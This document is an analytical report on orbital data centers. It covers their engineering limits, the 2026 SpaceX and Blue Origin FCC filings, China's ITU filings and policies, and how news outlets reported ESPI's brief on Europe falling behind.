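# China's investment and Europe's lag in orbital data centers after the 2026 US filings

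## What an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites joined by laser links, whose main job is computing for users. Its processors are the payload, and the rest of the spacecraft powers, cools and connects them. Most other satellites that carry computers use them to support a different job, such as taking weather pictures or relaying internet signals. American companies have asked regulators for permission to launch tens of thousands or more of these computing satellites, Chinese groups have put their first ones into orbit, and European institutions have mostly studied the idea.

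*Data Centres in Space* (2025), a report from the European Space Policy Institute (ESPI) in Vienna, describes a plan by the American startup Starcloud for a 5-gigawatt facility at the center of a solar array 4 kilometers on a side. Other designs spread the processors over thousands of smaller satellites, but nobody has flown anything close to either kind.

The case for putting data centers in orbit starts with electricity. Data centers use about 4% of US electricity and may account for nearly half the growth in demand to 2030, according to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute. The usual bottleneck is delivering the power, because grid connections, transmission lines and equipment take years. A satellite generates its own power, and a solar panel in the right orbit collects up to eight times as much energy per year as one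 at mid-latitude on Earth, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Suncatcher project. A satellite also needs no land or cooling water, and *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) adds that it avoids permitting delays and opposition from environmental groups. The drawback is the cost of building in orbit, since every panel and radiator must be launched by rocket.

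### Two uses that news reports run together

Onboard processing handles data that satellites gather in space. An Earth-observation satellite sees a given ground station for only a few minutes per pass and often collects more data than it can send. Much of what it sends has little value. ESPI estimates that about a third of the data from Landsat 8, an American imaging satellite, is high-value. An onboard processor can discard low-value data before transmission. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 discarded images spoiled by cloud.

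Processing data in orbit can be worthwhile even with a single chip on one satellite. If software on the satellite cuts the data in each observation tenfold, the same radio link can carry ten times as many observations. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues that the right test here is how much each added kilogram and watt is worth to the mission, not what a data center costs on the ground.

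Satellites that run workloads for users on Earth have to compete directly with ordinary data centers, because the customers and most of their data are on the ground and orbit adds little value as a location. They also need gateway satellites, ground stations and a control network, which are affordable only when their cost is spread over a large amount of computing. The power shortage they are supposed to relieve is measured in gigawatts. Turyshev calculates from official projections that the average load of US data centers will grow by 17 to 46 gigawatts between 2023 and 2028. Supplying one gigawatt, about the size of the largest AI data centers on the ground, would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, not counting spares.

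In a middle case, processors ride on communications satellites that already have the links, pointing systems and operators. But the distinction that matters most for judging China and Europe is between satellites that filter their own images and satellites that provide a cloud service. A dozen satellites that sort their own pictures can be useful, but they are poor evidence that anyone can run a gigawatt of AI in orbit. China's Three-Body constellation, the best-known example, leans toward onboard processing. ESPI says it emphasizes inference, filtering and compression in orbit, so that only refined results go down to Earth.

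### Solar panels and the dawn-dusk orbit

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter facing the Sun. Solar cells that are 30% efficient convert that into about 408 watts of electricity. Generating one gigawatt therefore takes about 2.45 square kilometers of cells.

That assumes new cells, packed without gaps and aimed perfectly, with all the power going to the chips. Real cells degrade, wiring loses power, and the pumps, radios and pointing systems need electricity too. Turyshev calculates that a design delivering 1 megawatt to its processors needs 5,640 square meters of panel, compared with 2,450 under the ideal assumptions. At that rate, a gigawatt requires 5.6 square kilometers. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) uses the International Space Station's 2,250 square meters of panels to show how large the proposed satellites are.

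The panels also need to stay in sunlight. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit can spend 36 of every 95 minutes in Earth's shadow. Designers favor a dawn-dusk orbit, which runs nearly over the poles and follows the line between day and night. Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates the orbit's plane, and at the right tilt the plane turns once a year, so it keeps facing the Sun. Power is then nearly constant, batteries can be small, and one side of the satellite can stay in shade, which helps with cooling.

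Boley and colleagues show that this orbit is free of eclipses only above about 1,400 kilometers. Engineering papers often treat it as eclipse-free anyway, as Turyshev does for an altitude of 600 kilometers. The orbit's plane turns around Earth's tilted axis, so near one of the solstices part of a lower orbit passes through Earth's shadow on every lap. At 800 kilometers this eclipse season lasts about 74 days, according to *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (2026).

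By Turyshev's eclipse formula, a satellite in a 600-kilometer dawn-dusk orbit spends at most about 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in darkness. Batteries to cover that period would add roughly 3 or 4 tonnes to a 1-megawatt design whose panels and radiators weigh 29 tonnes. The extra mass is significant but would hardly make the design unworkable. An operator could instead pause computing during the eclipse or use a higher orbit. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) places its satellites at about 1,600 kilometers, but higher orbits bring more radiation.

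### Processors under radiation

Radiation wears chips out as the dose builds up over years, and single particles flip bits at random. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested ordinary hardware, Google's Trillium AI chip and its host server, in a proton beam. They expected a dose of about 750 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years in orbit. The chip's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, and a chip that took 15,000 rad suffered no permanent failure. At one answer per second, flipped bits would silently corrupt about one answer in 3 million. The team considers this rate probably acceptable for running a finished model but leaves open how it would affect training, where undetected errors are a particular concern.

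The comfortable margin depends on the shielding. Google's figure of 750 rad assumes the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum. For a similar orbit behind 3.5 millimeters, Turyshev cites about 5,000 rad over five years, well above the dose at which the memory began to behave irregularly. Thicker shielding adds mass, which raises launch costs. Technicians also cannot replace failed chips in orbit, so an operator has to launch spares from the start.

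### Radiators

Nearly all the electricity a processor uses becomes heat, and in a vacuum there is no air or water to carry it away. Unless it ejects material, a spacecraft can permanently get rid of heat only by radiating it as infrared light. Each side of a radiator panel radiates εσT⁴ watts per square meter, where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter.

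A radiator panel at 300 kelvin (about 27 °C) with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 413 watts per square meter from each face, or 827 watts per square meter of panel if both faces radiate. Radiating 10 kilowatts takes about 12 square meters of panel. Radiating one gigawatt takes about 1.2 square kilometers, half the area of the ideal solar array.

Like the solar figure, this is a best case. A radiator in orbit also absorbs sunlight, sunlight reflected off Earth, and Earth's own heat, and other parts of the spacecraft block some of its view of space. Turyshev allows for these and finds that the 1-megawatt design needs 2,500 square meters of emitting surface with a radiator at 350 kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the same equation gives about 6,200 square meters, compared with about 2,420 in the ideal case, counting both faces.

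Temperature has a large effect on radiator size because radiated heat rises with its fourth power. Going from 350 to 385 kelvin cuts the ideal area by nearly a third. But 350 kelvin is already 77 °C, and the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow toward it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the drawbacks of a hotter radiator as shorter chip life, more leakage current and thinner timing margins.

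### Laser links and ground stations

A large AI job can use thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. On the ground, short optical cables carry that traffic. In orbit, lasers between satellites have to carry it, and commercial ones reach 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that each link needs about 10,000 gigabits per second. They propose flying the satellites very close together, because a laser beam spreads and the power it delivers falls with the square of the distance. Their example cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometer, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In a laboratory test, they reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction. Jobs that fit on a single satellite don't need these links, which is one reason to expect them first.

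Getting data to and from the ground is a separate problem. NASA showed a 200-gigabit laser link between low orbit and Earth in 2023, but that is a peak rate. Clouds block lasers, and a satellite is often out of sight of every ground station. Turyshev calculates that a 100-gigabit terminal would average 13 gigabits per second if it had a station in view a fifth of the time and four stations each had clear skies half the time. Doubling the number of stations would barely raise that average, because the main limit by then is how often the satellite has a station in view.

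For a 1-megawatt satellite, even a 200-gigabit terminal allows only about 15 gigabytes of traffic per kilowatt-hour of computing. That is enough for long calculations on data already in orbit, but not for services that repeatedly access storage on Earth. It would probably be enough for a text chatbot, since an answer is only a few kilobytes, though the delay might annoy users.

Small satellites can receive much less data. The research satellites that Li and colleagues run from Beijing receive tens to hundreds of kilobits per second during four to six daily contacts of about ten minutes each. Uploading one complete image-recognition program would take roughly two weeks.

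### TOPS, POPS and watts

Chinese projects usually state their computing capacity in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or POPS (quadrillions). These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the number format. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, so one chip can have several ratings, with the highest for the lowest-precision format.

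The published figures aren't always consistent, either. For the first twelve Three-Body satellites, ESPI reports about 744 TOPS per satellite and about 5 POPS for the group, but twelve satellites at 744 TOPS each would total about 8.9 POPS. Presumably 744 TOPS is the rating of the strongest satellites rather than the average.

Even a correct TOPS rating describes peak performance, which the satellite may be unable to sustain. Li and colleagues measured this on BUPT-1, a small satellite with two AI accelerators. One accelerator ran at full load for about nine hours before the surface that carried away its heat reached the 30 °C limit. With both running, the surface reached it in about 40 minutes, and the satellite had shut down both tasks within two hours. Doubling the nominal TOPS therefore reduced the amount of work the satellite did before its hardware had to cool.

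Power in watts is the safer measure for comparing projects. It determines the area of panels and radiators, doesn't change with the number format, and is also used for data centers on the ground. But power figures are comparable only if they cover the same equipment. Turyshev counts only the power that reaches the processors and assumes another 25% for everything else on board. By that estimate, the same project looks 25% bigger if a company quotes its total power supply instead of its computing power. Two projects with equal power can still differ considerably in how much they compute, because newer chips do more work per watt.

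## The SpaceX and Blue Origin filings

To operate a satellite constellation from the United States, a company needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which decides who may use which radio frequencies. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to operate up to one million computing satellites. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied on March 19 for up to 51,600. By early December the FCC had approved SpaceX's constellation with conditions and was still reviewing other companies' proposals.

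### What SpaceX asked for

SpaceX proposed orbits 500 to 2,000 kilometers up, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Some satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits, the family that includes the dawn-dusk orbit, and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. A satellite in a 30-degree orbit passes through Earth's shadow on most revolutions, so the argument that orbital data centers would have near-constant sunlight applies to only part of the plan. Lasers would link the satellites to each other and to Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which would carry the traffic to the ground.

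SpaceX described the system to the FCC as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy of its star. According to SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* (2026), part of the same application, the more immediate purpose is to supply AI computing to consumers, companies and governments.

That document asks the FCC to exempt SpaceX from its usual processing round, launch deadlines and bond. When several constellations want the same frequencies, the FCC normally holds a processing round, collecting competing applications until a cut-off date so that the first applicant can't shut out the rest. A licensee must launch half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine. It must also post a bond that rises from $1 million to $5 million, which it can lose if it falls behind.

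SpaceX argued that these rules exist to stop companies from hoarding frequencies. It wanted radio only as a backup for its lasers, and it offered to cause no interference and to claim no protection from interference by others. In a May 29 letter, SpaceX told the FCC that normally none of its satellites would be transmitting by radio.

This is a reasonable argument about radio, but a million satellites take up room in orbit whether or not they transmit. A deadline is also one of the few tests of whether an applicant really intends to launch as many satellites as it proposes. The bond would have been a weak test anyway, because $5 million spread over a million satellites is only $5 each.

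### What Blue Origin asked for

Blue Origin's constellation, Project Sunrise, would use only sun-synchronous orbits, between 500 and 1,800 kilometers. Blue Origin's *Application* (2026) gives 300 to 1,000 satellites per orbital plane, which works out to 52 to 172 planes. A thousand satellites spaced evenly around one plane would be 43 to 51 kilometers apart, depending on altitude. That is hundreds of times the spacing in Google's Suncatcher design. Such wide spacing looks better suited to many separate servers than to one big machine, though the application does not rule out tighter clusters.

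The company says orbital computing would complement data centers on the ground and relieve pressure on power grids and water supplies. It also contends that constant sunlight and the absence of land costs "fundamentally lower the marginal cost of compute capacity", but it gives no supporting figures.

Blue Origin requested the same exemptions as SpaceX. It also asked the FCC to waive the requirement for a complete application because the company was still designing the satellite. Blue Origin promised to revise its plan for limiting debris as the design matured.

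Project Sunrise also depends on TeraWave, a second constellation that would carry its traffic to the ground. Blue Origin applied for that communications network only in January and has yet to build it. SpaceX, by contrast, has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

Starcloud, the startup with the 5-gigawatt plan, has also applied to the FCC, asking for the same relief from the deadlines and bond on the same grounds.

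### The objections and the approval

Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to reject SpaceX's application. Amazon, which is building Leo, a competitor to Starlink, called the proposal a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and said SpaceX would need "centuries" to carry it out, according to CNBC's report, quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in response that Amazon was behind on its own satellites, which was true but didn't answer the objection.

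The other complaints concerned debris, collisions, radio interference and the night sky. SpaceX answered the petitions on March 16 in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). According to Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh*, SpaceX had already set a collision-avoidance threshold in its technical filing at a probability of 1 in 100,000, stricter than common industry practice, and expected to dispose of more than 99% of its satellites successfully. Although that rate is good for an ordinary constellation, a 1% failure rate among a million satellites would leave 10,000 dead ones in orbit, nearly as many as SpaceX has there today.

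The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. The order describes the decision as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", as EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026) reports. SpaceX got its million satellites, but on narrower terms than it had requested in January:

| | January application | November approval |
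|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 500–2,000 km | 500–1,002 km |
| Radio downlink | 18.3–19.3 GHz | 18.8–19.3 GHz, for backup and emergencies only |
| Deadlines | None | Four, from 2033 to 2040 |

The altitude limit rules out the higher dawn-dusk orbits that avoid eclipses entirely, so even the best-placed Starmind satellites will need batteries or have to pause during part of the year.

The FCC deferred SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the agency ruled it had no jurisdiction over astronomy and the environment. The astronomers said they were "disheartened and dismayed".

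Project Sunrise has met opposition too. NASA filed an objection with the FCC in early May, according to SatNews' *NASA Objects to Blue Origin's "Project Sunrise"* (2026). When the FCC approved Starmind, Smith noted that no other company's orbital data center had a license.

### What a license or a filing commits a company to

SpaceX must have one Starmind satellite working by November 25, 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040. It can therefore keep its license for seven years with nothing in orbit. SpaceX would have to add about 133,000 satellites a year between 2035 and 2038, and 250,000 a year, or nearly 700 a day, in the last two years. These figures exclude replacements for satellites that wear out.

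SpaceX's million satellites are best read as a ceiling rather than a requirement. Newsweek notes that the authorization doesn't specify whether the company has to launch them all. Under the FCC's ordinary rules, an operator that misses a deadline loses its bond and keeps permission only for the satellites it already operates, so the FCC can lower the ceiling if SpaceX falls behind.

The FCC can also give companies more time to meet launch deadlines. Amazon's license required it to launch half of its first 3,236 satellites by the end of July 2026. GeekWire reported in the spring that the company was behind schedule and had asked for an extension. The FCC had meanwhile given it permission to expand the constellation to more than 7,700 satellites.

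A second set of deadlines comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies between countries. Governments file there on behalf of their operators. Earlier filings have priority, and operators that file later have to work around them. To keep its priority, an operator must put a satellite into one of the filed orbits within seven years and keep it there for 90 days. It then has two more years to reach 10% of the constellation, five to reach half and seven to complete it. The FCC's timetable for Starmind follows the same steps, counted from the license date.

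An operator that misses an ITU deployment deadline has its claim reduced. If it falls short of 10% at the first step, it keeps the right to ten times the number of satellites it has launched. If it falls short at the halfway step, it keeps the right to twice that number, and at the final step it keeps only what it has in orbit. If it launches nothing in the first seven years, the whole claim lapses.

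These rules make it cheap to file for far more satellites than anyone expects to launch. In 2021 Rwanda filed for Cinnamon-937, a constellation of more than 300,000 satellites, and nothing close to that size has been launched. Blue Origin had submitted nothing to the ITU for Project Sunrise when it applied to the FCC.

### China's filings for 193,428 satellites

In December 2025 China filed with the ITU for two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 satellites each. The total of 193,428 is nearly four times the size of Project Sunrise. The filings' date and size may make them look like China's answer to the American plans, or even a head start on them.

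No public information links the two constellations to data centers. An ITU filing lists orbits and frequencies, so a filing for orbital data centers would look much like one for broadband satellites. The American applications also show that a computing constellation needs little radio spectrum if lasers carry its data, so a large claim on radio frequencies, if anything, fits a communications network slightly better. ADA Space, the company behind the Three-Body satellites, has its own ITU approval.

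The filings don't commit China to much in the near term either. It has until December 2032 to put the first satellite of each constellation into use. It would then need about 9,700 in each by December 2034, about 48,400 by December 2037, and all of them by December 2039. If China had launched 1,000 satellites for CTC-1 by the end of 2034, the ITU would cut that constellation from 96,714 to 10,000. Until 2032, the filings are evidence that China wants to keep the option of launching large constellations, but very little evidence about its plans for computing in orbit.

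No European operator is known to have filed for a computing constellation on this scale. A European company would normally file through its national regulator and the ITU, and would need the FCC only to serve American customers, so its absence from the FCC's docket would mean little on its own. SpaceX and Blue Origin both gave up any claim to priority over radio frequencies, so their applications have not shut European operators out.

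Room in the best orbits is a more serious concern. The FCC doesn't reserve orbits for anyone, but a European constellation that arrived in 2040 would have to fit around whatever SpaceX had already put there. For now the problem exists only in filings, and Europe could file its own claim fairly cheaply.

### What American companies have flown

The clearest American example in orbit is Starcloud-1, which carries only one Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centers on the ground. Starcloud, an American company with European founders, launched it in November 2025. Stewart (2026), petitioning the FCC against SpaceX's application, cited the satellite as proof that SpaceX's system was not the first of its kind. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so a gigawatt would power well over a million of them.

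Starcloud planned another launch for October 2026, but there is no confirmation that it took place. According to Converge Digest, the company has signed a contract to fit Starlink laser terminals to its next generation of satellites, which makes SpaceX a supplier as well as a competitor.

SpaceX's computing satellites are still designs. In March 2026 it presented the AI Sat Mini, with 100 kilowatts for AI processors, according to *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* (2026), a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog. SpaceX also has a design called AI1, and in early December it announced computing hardware with Nvidia. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the size of a Starmind satellite as 70 to 75 meters.

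If every Starmind satellite had 100 kilowatts of computing power, the full constellation would reach 100 gigawatts, at least twice the growth in average load that Turyshev calculates for all US data centers between 2023 and 2028. At the same power per satellite, Project Sunrise would reach about 5 gigawatts. But SpaceX told the FCC that it would build several versions of the hardware, and the deadlines depend only on the number of satellites, so SpaceX could meet all of them with much smaller satellites.

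Google has chosen Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket to launch an AI satellite in 2029, according to SatNews' *Google Selects Blue Origin's New Glenn Rocket for 2029 AI Satellite Launch* (2026).

### Did China move after the American filings?

In August 2026 Euronews and the Swedish outlet Realtid reported that China was putting billions into orbital data centers while Europe fell behind. The dates don't support reading China's investment as a response to the SpaceX and Blue Origin filings, or Europe's lag as a failure to respond to them.

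| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | China launches the first twelve Three-Body satellites |
| November 2025 | Starcloud launches Starcloud-1; Google publishes its Suncatcher paper; Beijing presents a plan for data centers in orbit |
| December 2025 | China files with the ITU for two constellations of 96,714 satellites |
| January 30, 2026 | SpaceX applies to the FCC for one million satellites |
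| March 19, 2026 | Blue Origin applies for 51,600 |
| August 2026 | ESPI publishes its brief, and the news reports follow |
| November 25, 2026 | The FCC approves Starmind |
| Early December 2026 | SpaceX and Nvidia announce computing hardware |

China had computing satellites in orbit eight months before SpaceX filed. The filings can't have caused that launch, Beijing's plan or the ITU claims. Earlier American work might have somewhat influenced the plan and the claims, since Starcloud and Google were both in the news in November 2025. But Beijing presented its plan that same month, and a city government probably needs more than a few weeks to prepare one.

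Chinese decisions from February 2026 onward are harder to judge. Chinese projects could usefully cite an American application for a million satellites when seeking money from a bank or ministry, and it may have helped some of them get funding. The order of events is consistent with that, but showing it would require evidence from the lenders or officials.

The filings more plausibly changed how people outside China saw the subject. European specialists already knew about the idea, since ESPI had published a full report on data centers in space in 2025. SpaceX added a rivalry and a number large enough to make general news. When the FCC approved Starmind, Carr presented it as a way to extend America's lead in "Super Intelligence", and Newsweek described the United States as entering an emerging competition with China. By then, the first Three-Body satellites had been in orbit for eighteen months.

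## The August 2026 brief behind the news reports

ESPI published the policy brief *Constellating Compute: China's Domestic Policy Towards Orbital Data Centre Leadership* on August 5, 2026. The institute warns that Europe may come to depend on foreign satellites to process its own space data. Euronews and Realtid both credit the brief to ESPI and name no individual authors. The European Space Agency helped found ESPI, and European agencies and companies would benefit from the spending ESPI recommends. That is a reason to check the argument, but not to dismiss it.

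ESPI had given much the same warning nine months earlier, according to Euronews' *Europe risks falling behind in space data centre race, new report warns* (2025). It had also asked the EU for an initiative with a clear roadmap to commercial deployment. The August brief added an explanation of how China had got ahead.

### How ESPI explains China's lead

Lahiri's August 13 Euronews article, *China's lead in orbital data centres risks leaving Europe behind*, summarizes ESPI's account of the Chinese method. State bodies draft policy at the top, and private and state-owned companies adapt to it. Cities and provinces offer incentives, and the state supports working groups and organizations outside government.

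CASC, the state-owned main contractor of China's space program, agreed a five-year plan for the sector in January 2026. China Mobile and several startups announced constellations. Beijing's city government asked for project proposals in June. The industry ministry set up a committee in April to coordinate standards, according to KrASIA's *The AI space race*.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of announcements, and the 2026 measures came too late to explain the only Chinese constellation that Lahiri describes as already in orbit. ADA Space launched the twelve Three-Body satellites in May 2025, eight months before CASC agreed its plan and more than a year before Beijing's call for proposals. Older policies may well have helped ADA Space. The 2026 measures are better evidence of what China might launch next.

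### From the brief to the headlines

The first report appeared on the day of publication. SpaceNews' *Think tank warns Europe’s orbital compute gap is widening* (2026) opens with the risk that Europe will depend on "foreign orbital computing infrastructure", which it attributes to American companies as well as China's government-led push. A Ukrainian government space site's summary of the article, *Europe is significantly behind in orbital calculations*, also covers both countries. Its American examples are Starcloud and Cowboy Space, startups valued at more than $1 billion each.

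Eight days later, Euronews mentioned only China in its headline. That is fair to a brief with China's policy in its title, but Lahiri covers American progress in just half a sentence and names no American company.

Lahiri adds material from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, including CASC's plan for gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure in space. Lahiri cautions that the policy documents behind that plan are apparently not public, and that Euronews had no independent confirmation of what CGTN reported.

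Realtid followed on August 16 with *Framtidens datacenter flyttar ut i rymden* ("The data centers of the future are moving into space") (Colliander, 2026), which relied mainly on the Euronews article and credited it. Its opening paragraph makes a stronger claim than the original. Euronews had reported that Europe risked losing access to orbital information if the gap widened significantly. Realtid opened by saying that development is already moving so fast that Europe risks losing control of its own space data, and mentioned the condition about a widening gap only a few paragraphs later.

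Colliander left out Φ-sat-2, an Earth-observation satellite with onboard AI that ESA developed with the British company Open Cosmos. It was the only European hardware in the Euronews article. Without it, Europe's record consists of a research project called ASCEND and a French startup's plans.

Realtid did restore some of the American side. Using CNBC reports, Colliander describes how Starcloud trained an AI model in orbit and how Google plans to fly its own chips in Project Suncatcher. But neither Realtid nor Euronews mentions the SpaceX and Blue Origin filings, the largest plans in the field, although SpaceX had applied for its million satellites more than six months earlier. Neither article claims that China was responding to those plans.

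### Where the "billions" come from

Realtid uses the word "billions" in the short description it supplies to search engines and social media, "Kina uppges satsa miljarder" ("China is reportedly investing billions"). The only sum that large in either article is the €7.4 billion of debt financing that Orbital Chenguang, a Beijing startup, announced in April 2026. The startup also announced an equity round of undisclosed size.

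TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* gives the same figure in dollars and describes it as credit lines. A credit line is the most a bank is prepared to lend, so the company may have borrowed little or none of the money.

The claim became stronger as news outlets repeated it. Lahiri wrote that the company had announced the financing, and did not attribute the figure to ESPI. Colliander wrote that the company had reportedly received the money, and cited ESPI's report. Realtid's description names China instead of the company as the recipient and calls the loan an investment.

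Yet Colliander was also more skeptical about the money than the other writer. The Realtid article calls €7.4 billion a remarkably large sum for an early-stage company and advises treating it with the same caution as the CASC plan. Readers who reached that paragraph would have found a much weaker claim than the one in the description.

The direct public funding in these reports is far smaller than Orbital Chenguang's credit lines. KrASIA reports that the industry ministry's new incentives pay up to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, per research project. Matching the credit lines would take 5,600 awards of the maximum size. China's total spending is probably well above the sum of these awards, because state companies and laboratories also pay for satellites out of their own budgets, but none of these reports gives a figure for that spending. The reports do support the claim that banks were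 prepared to lend billions to one Chinese startup.

### The argument about dependence

ESPI's warning doesn't depend on the €7.4 billion. As Lahiri reports it, a much wider gap could force Europe to process its own space data through third parties, and Europe could lose access to orbital information. Getting from the gap to the loss of access takes some intermediate steps, which the news reports leave unstated. Written out in full, the argument would run roughly like this:

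1. China and the United States lead in orbital computing, and their lead will grow.
2. European satellites will increasingly need computing in orbit that they can't do on board.
3. Europe will have too few computing satellites of its own, so foreign operators will do the work.
4. A foreign operator that processes the data can keep Europe from getting it.

If all four hold, Europe risks losing access to its own space data.

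### How wide the gap is

China and the United States do lead, but by much less in hardware than in plans. NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) gives these counts for July 31, 2026, five days before ESPI published:

| Project | Country | Launched | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA Space (Three-Body and related constellations) | China | 12 | 2,800 |
| Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan (Xingshu Plan) | China | 0 | 1,000 |
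| Starcloud | United States | 1 | 88,000 |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | United States | 0 | 20,000 |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | United States | 0 | 51,600 |
| SpaceX (Starmind) | United States | 0 | 1,000,000 |

These six projects had 13 satellites in orbit and plans for more than 1.1 million. All 13 had been launched by the time ESPI gave its first warning in November 2025, so by this count the gap in orbit did not widen in the nine months before its second. But the number of planned satellites grew enormously, mainly because of SpaceX.

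Europe was mostly still discussing orbital data centers. In May 2026, companies, researchers and policymakers met in Brussels to consider what Europe should do, according to EU Space's *Orbital Data Centres workshop looks into the prospects of sovereign computing*. In December, Euronews' *Is space the next home for Europe's data centres?* (2026) reported that two companies were planning space computing.

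It's reasonable to expect the gap to widen, because SpaceX has its own rockets, already runs Starlink, and is well placed to put its planned data centers in orbit. But Europe is currently behind by a dozen small satellites and one Nvidia chip, which it could match with a modest program.

### Whether Europe would need foreign computers in orbit

A satellite's owner can put a processor on board, as ESA did with Φ-sat-2, and then no third party handles the raw data. China is concentrating on the same kind of computing. It aims to process space data in orbit, and KrASIA quotes the Chinese side as saying, "In China, energy on the ground is not the issue." China's current lead is therefore largely in work that a European operator can do on its own satellites.

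The dependence ESPI describes requires a different service, in which computing satellites receive data from other operators' spacecraft. Demand for that could come from satellites too small to process their own data, such as BUPT-1, which quickly reached its temperature limit. Their operators might prefer to send images by laser to a larger satellite nearby.

ESA is studying such a network under the name Cognitive Cloud Computing in Space. ESA's *From Space Data to Orbital Intelligence* (2026), a June slide deck, describes the technologies as mature but still being integrated into one architecture. Two parallel studies cover feasibility and a technical vision for the next ten years. If they lead to a working system, ESA could offer the service itself.

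Some proposed uses of orbital data centers don't involve space data. NSDPI considers AI training and large simulations the strongest near-term use, because operators can schedule them in batches. Europe could also buy this ordinary computing from orbital data centers, but it could run the same jobs on the ground, and buying it would not increase the threat to Europe's satellite images.

### What ESA did with its own data

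On September 30, eight weeks after ESPI published the brief, *European Space Agency signs up CGI and OVHcloud to build storage* (Cawley, 2026) reported that ESA had hired CGI, a Canadian IT company, and OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, to store its Earth-observation data on the ground. ESA expects to have 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) of this data by 2035.

ESA's plan for a very large archive on Earth is a good counterexample to the idea that Europe must process its space data in orbit or lose it. ESA can choose who stores the archived data and who works on it, and it already uses third parties for this, one of them from outside Europe. Using an outside company is harmless enough if ESA has an enforceable contract and can move the data elsewhere.

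The volume also looks manageable. To download all 500 petabytes by the end of 2035, ESA would need to average about 14 gigabits per second, which is close to Turyshev's estimate of what a single laser terminal could average. ESA has many satellites to share the load and already holds part of the archive.

By comparison, Analysys Mason's *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* forecasts 379 petabytes of data traffic for orbital data centers by 2035. The two figures measure different things, traffic and storage, so they don't show which will matter more. But although Analysys Mason expects orbital computing to grow quickly, the volume it forecasts wouldn't make a ground archive of ESA's size look obsolete.

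The storage contract is a limited counterexample, though, because an archive contains only data that reached the ground. It can't show how much data a satellite threw away because its radio link was too slow, or how much arrived too late to be useful.

### How Europe could lose access

If a European operator sent its images to a foreign company's computing satellite, the satellite would normally have to decrypt them to analyze them, so the company could copy them. The company could also delay the results or refuse to send them.

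Even then, the European operator could keep the originals and send them to its own ground stations. It would lose access entirely only if it had given up that option, for instance by building satellites with no adequate downlink of their own. A careful operator would avoid this, but a cheap enough service might tempt some to take the risk. Higher prices, loss of confidentiality and low priority during a crisis seem more likely than a complete loss of data.

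The foreign operator would also probably be American. Many European customers already use Starlink, while it's hard to imagine ESA or a European defense ministry routing sensitive images through a Chinese constellation. China's progress matters to Europe for other reasons, such as influence over technical standards and military competition. Dependence on SpaceX is the more realistic worry, so the original SpaceNews report, which warned about both the United States and China, gives a better picture than the later headlines about China.

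### Where the argument is stronger

Computing in orbit makes more sense when data loses value quickly. ESA lists as examples disaster alerts, maritime surveillance and "tip and cue", in which one satellite spots something and directs another to look closer. A ship sailing at 20 knots covers nearly 60 kilometers in one 95-minute orbit. If the first satellite has to wait that long to reach a ground station, the second may look in the wrong place.

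A processor on the first satellite would solve much of this, since a ship's position fits into a very short message. Europe also has the European Data Relay System, whose satellites receive images by laser and pass them to the ground. A foreign computing network would be hard to avoid only if a task needed both more computing power than the satellite could carry and faster answers than a relay could provide. Combining images from many satellites within minutes might be such a task.

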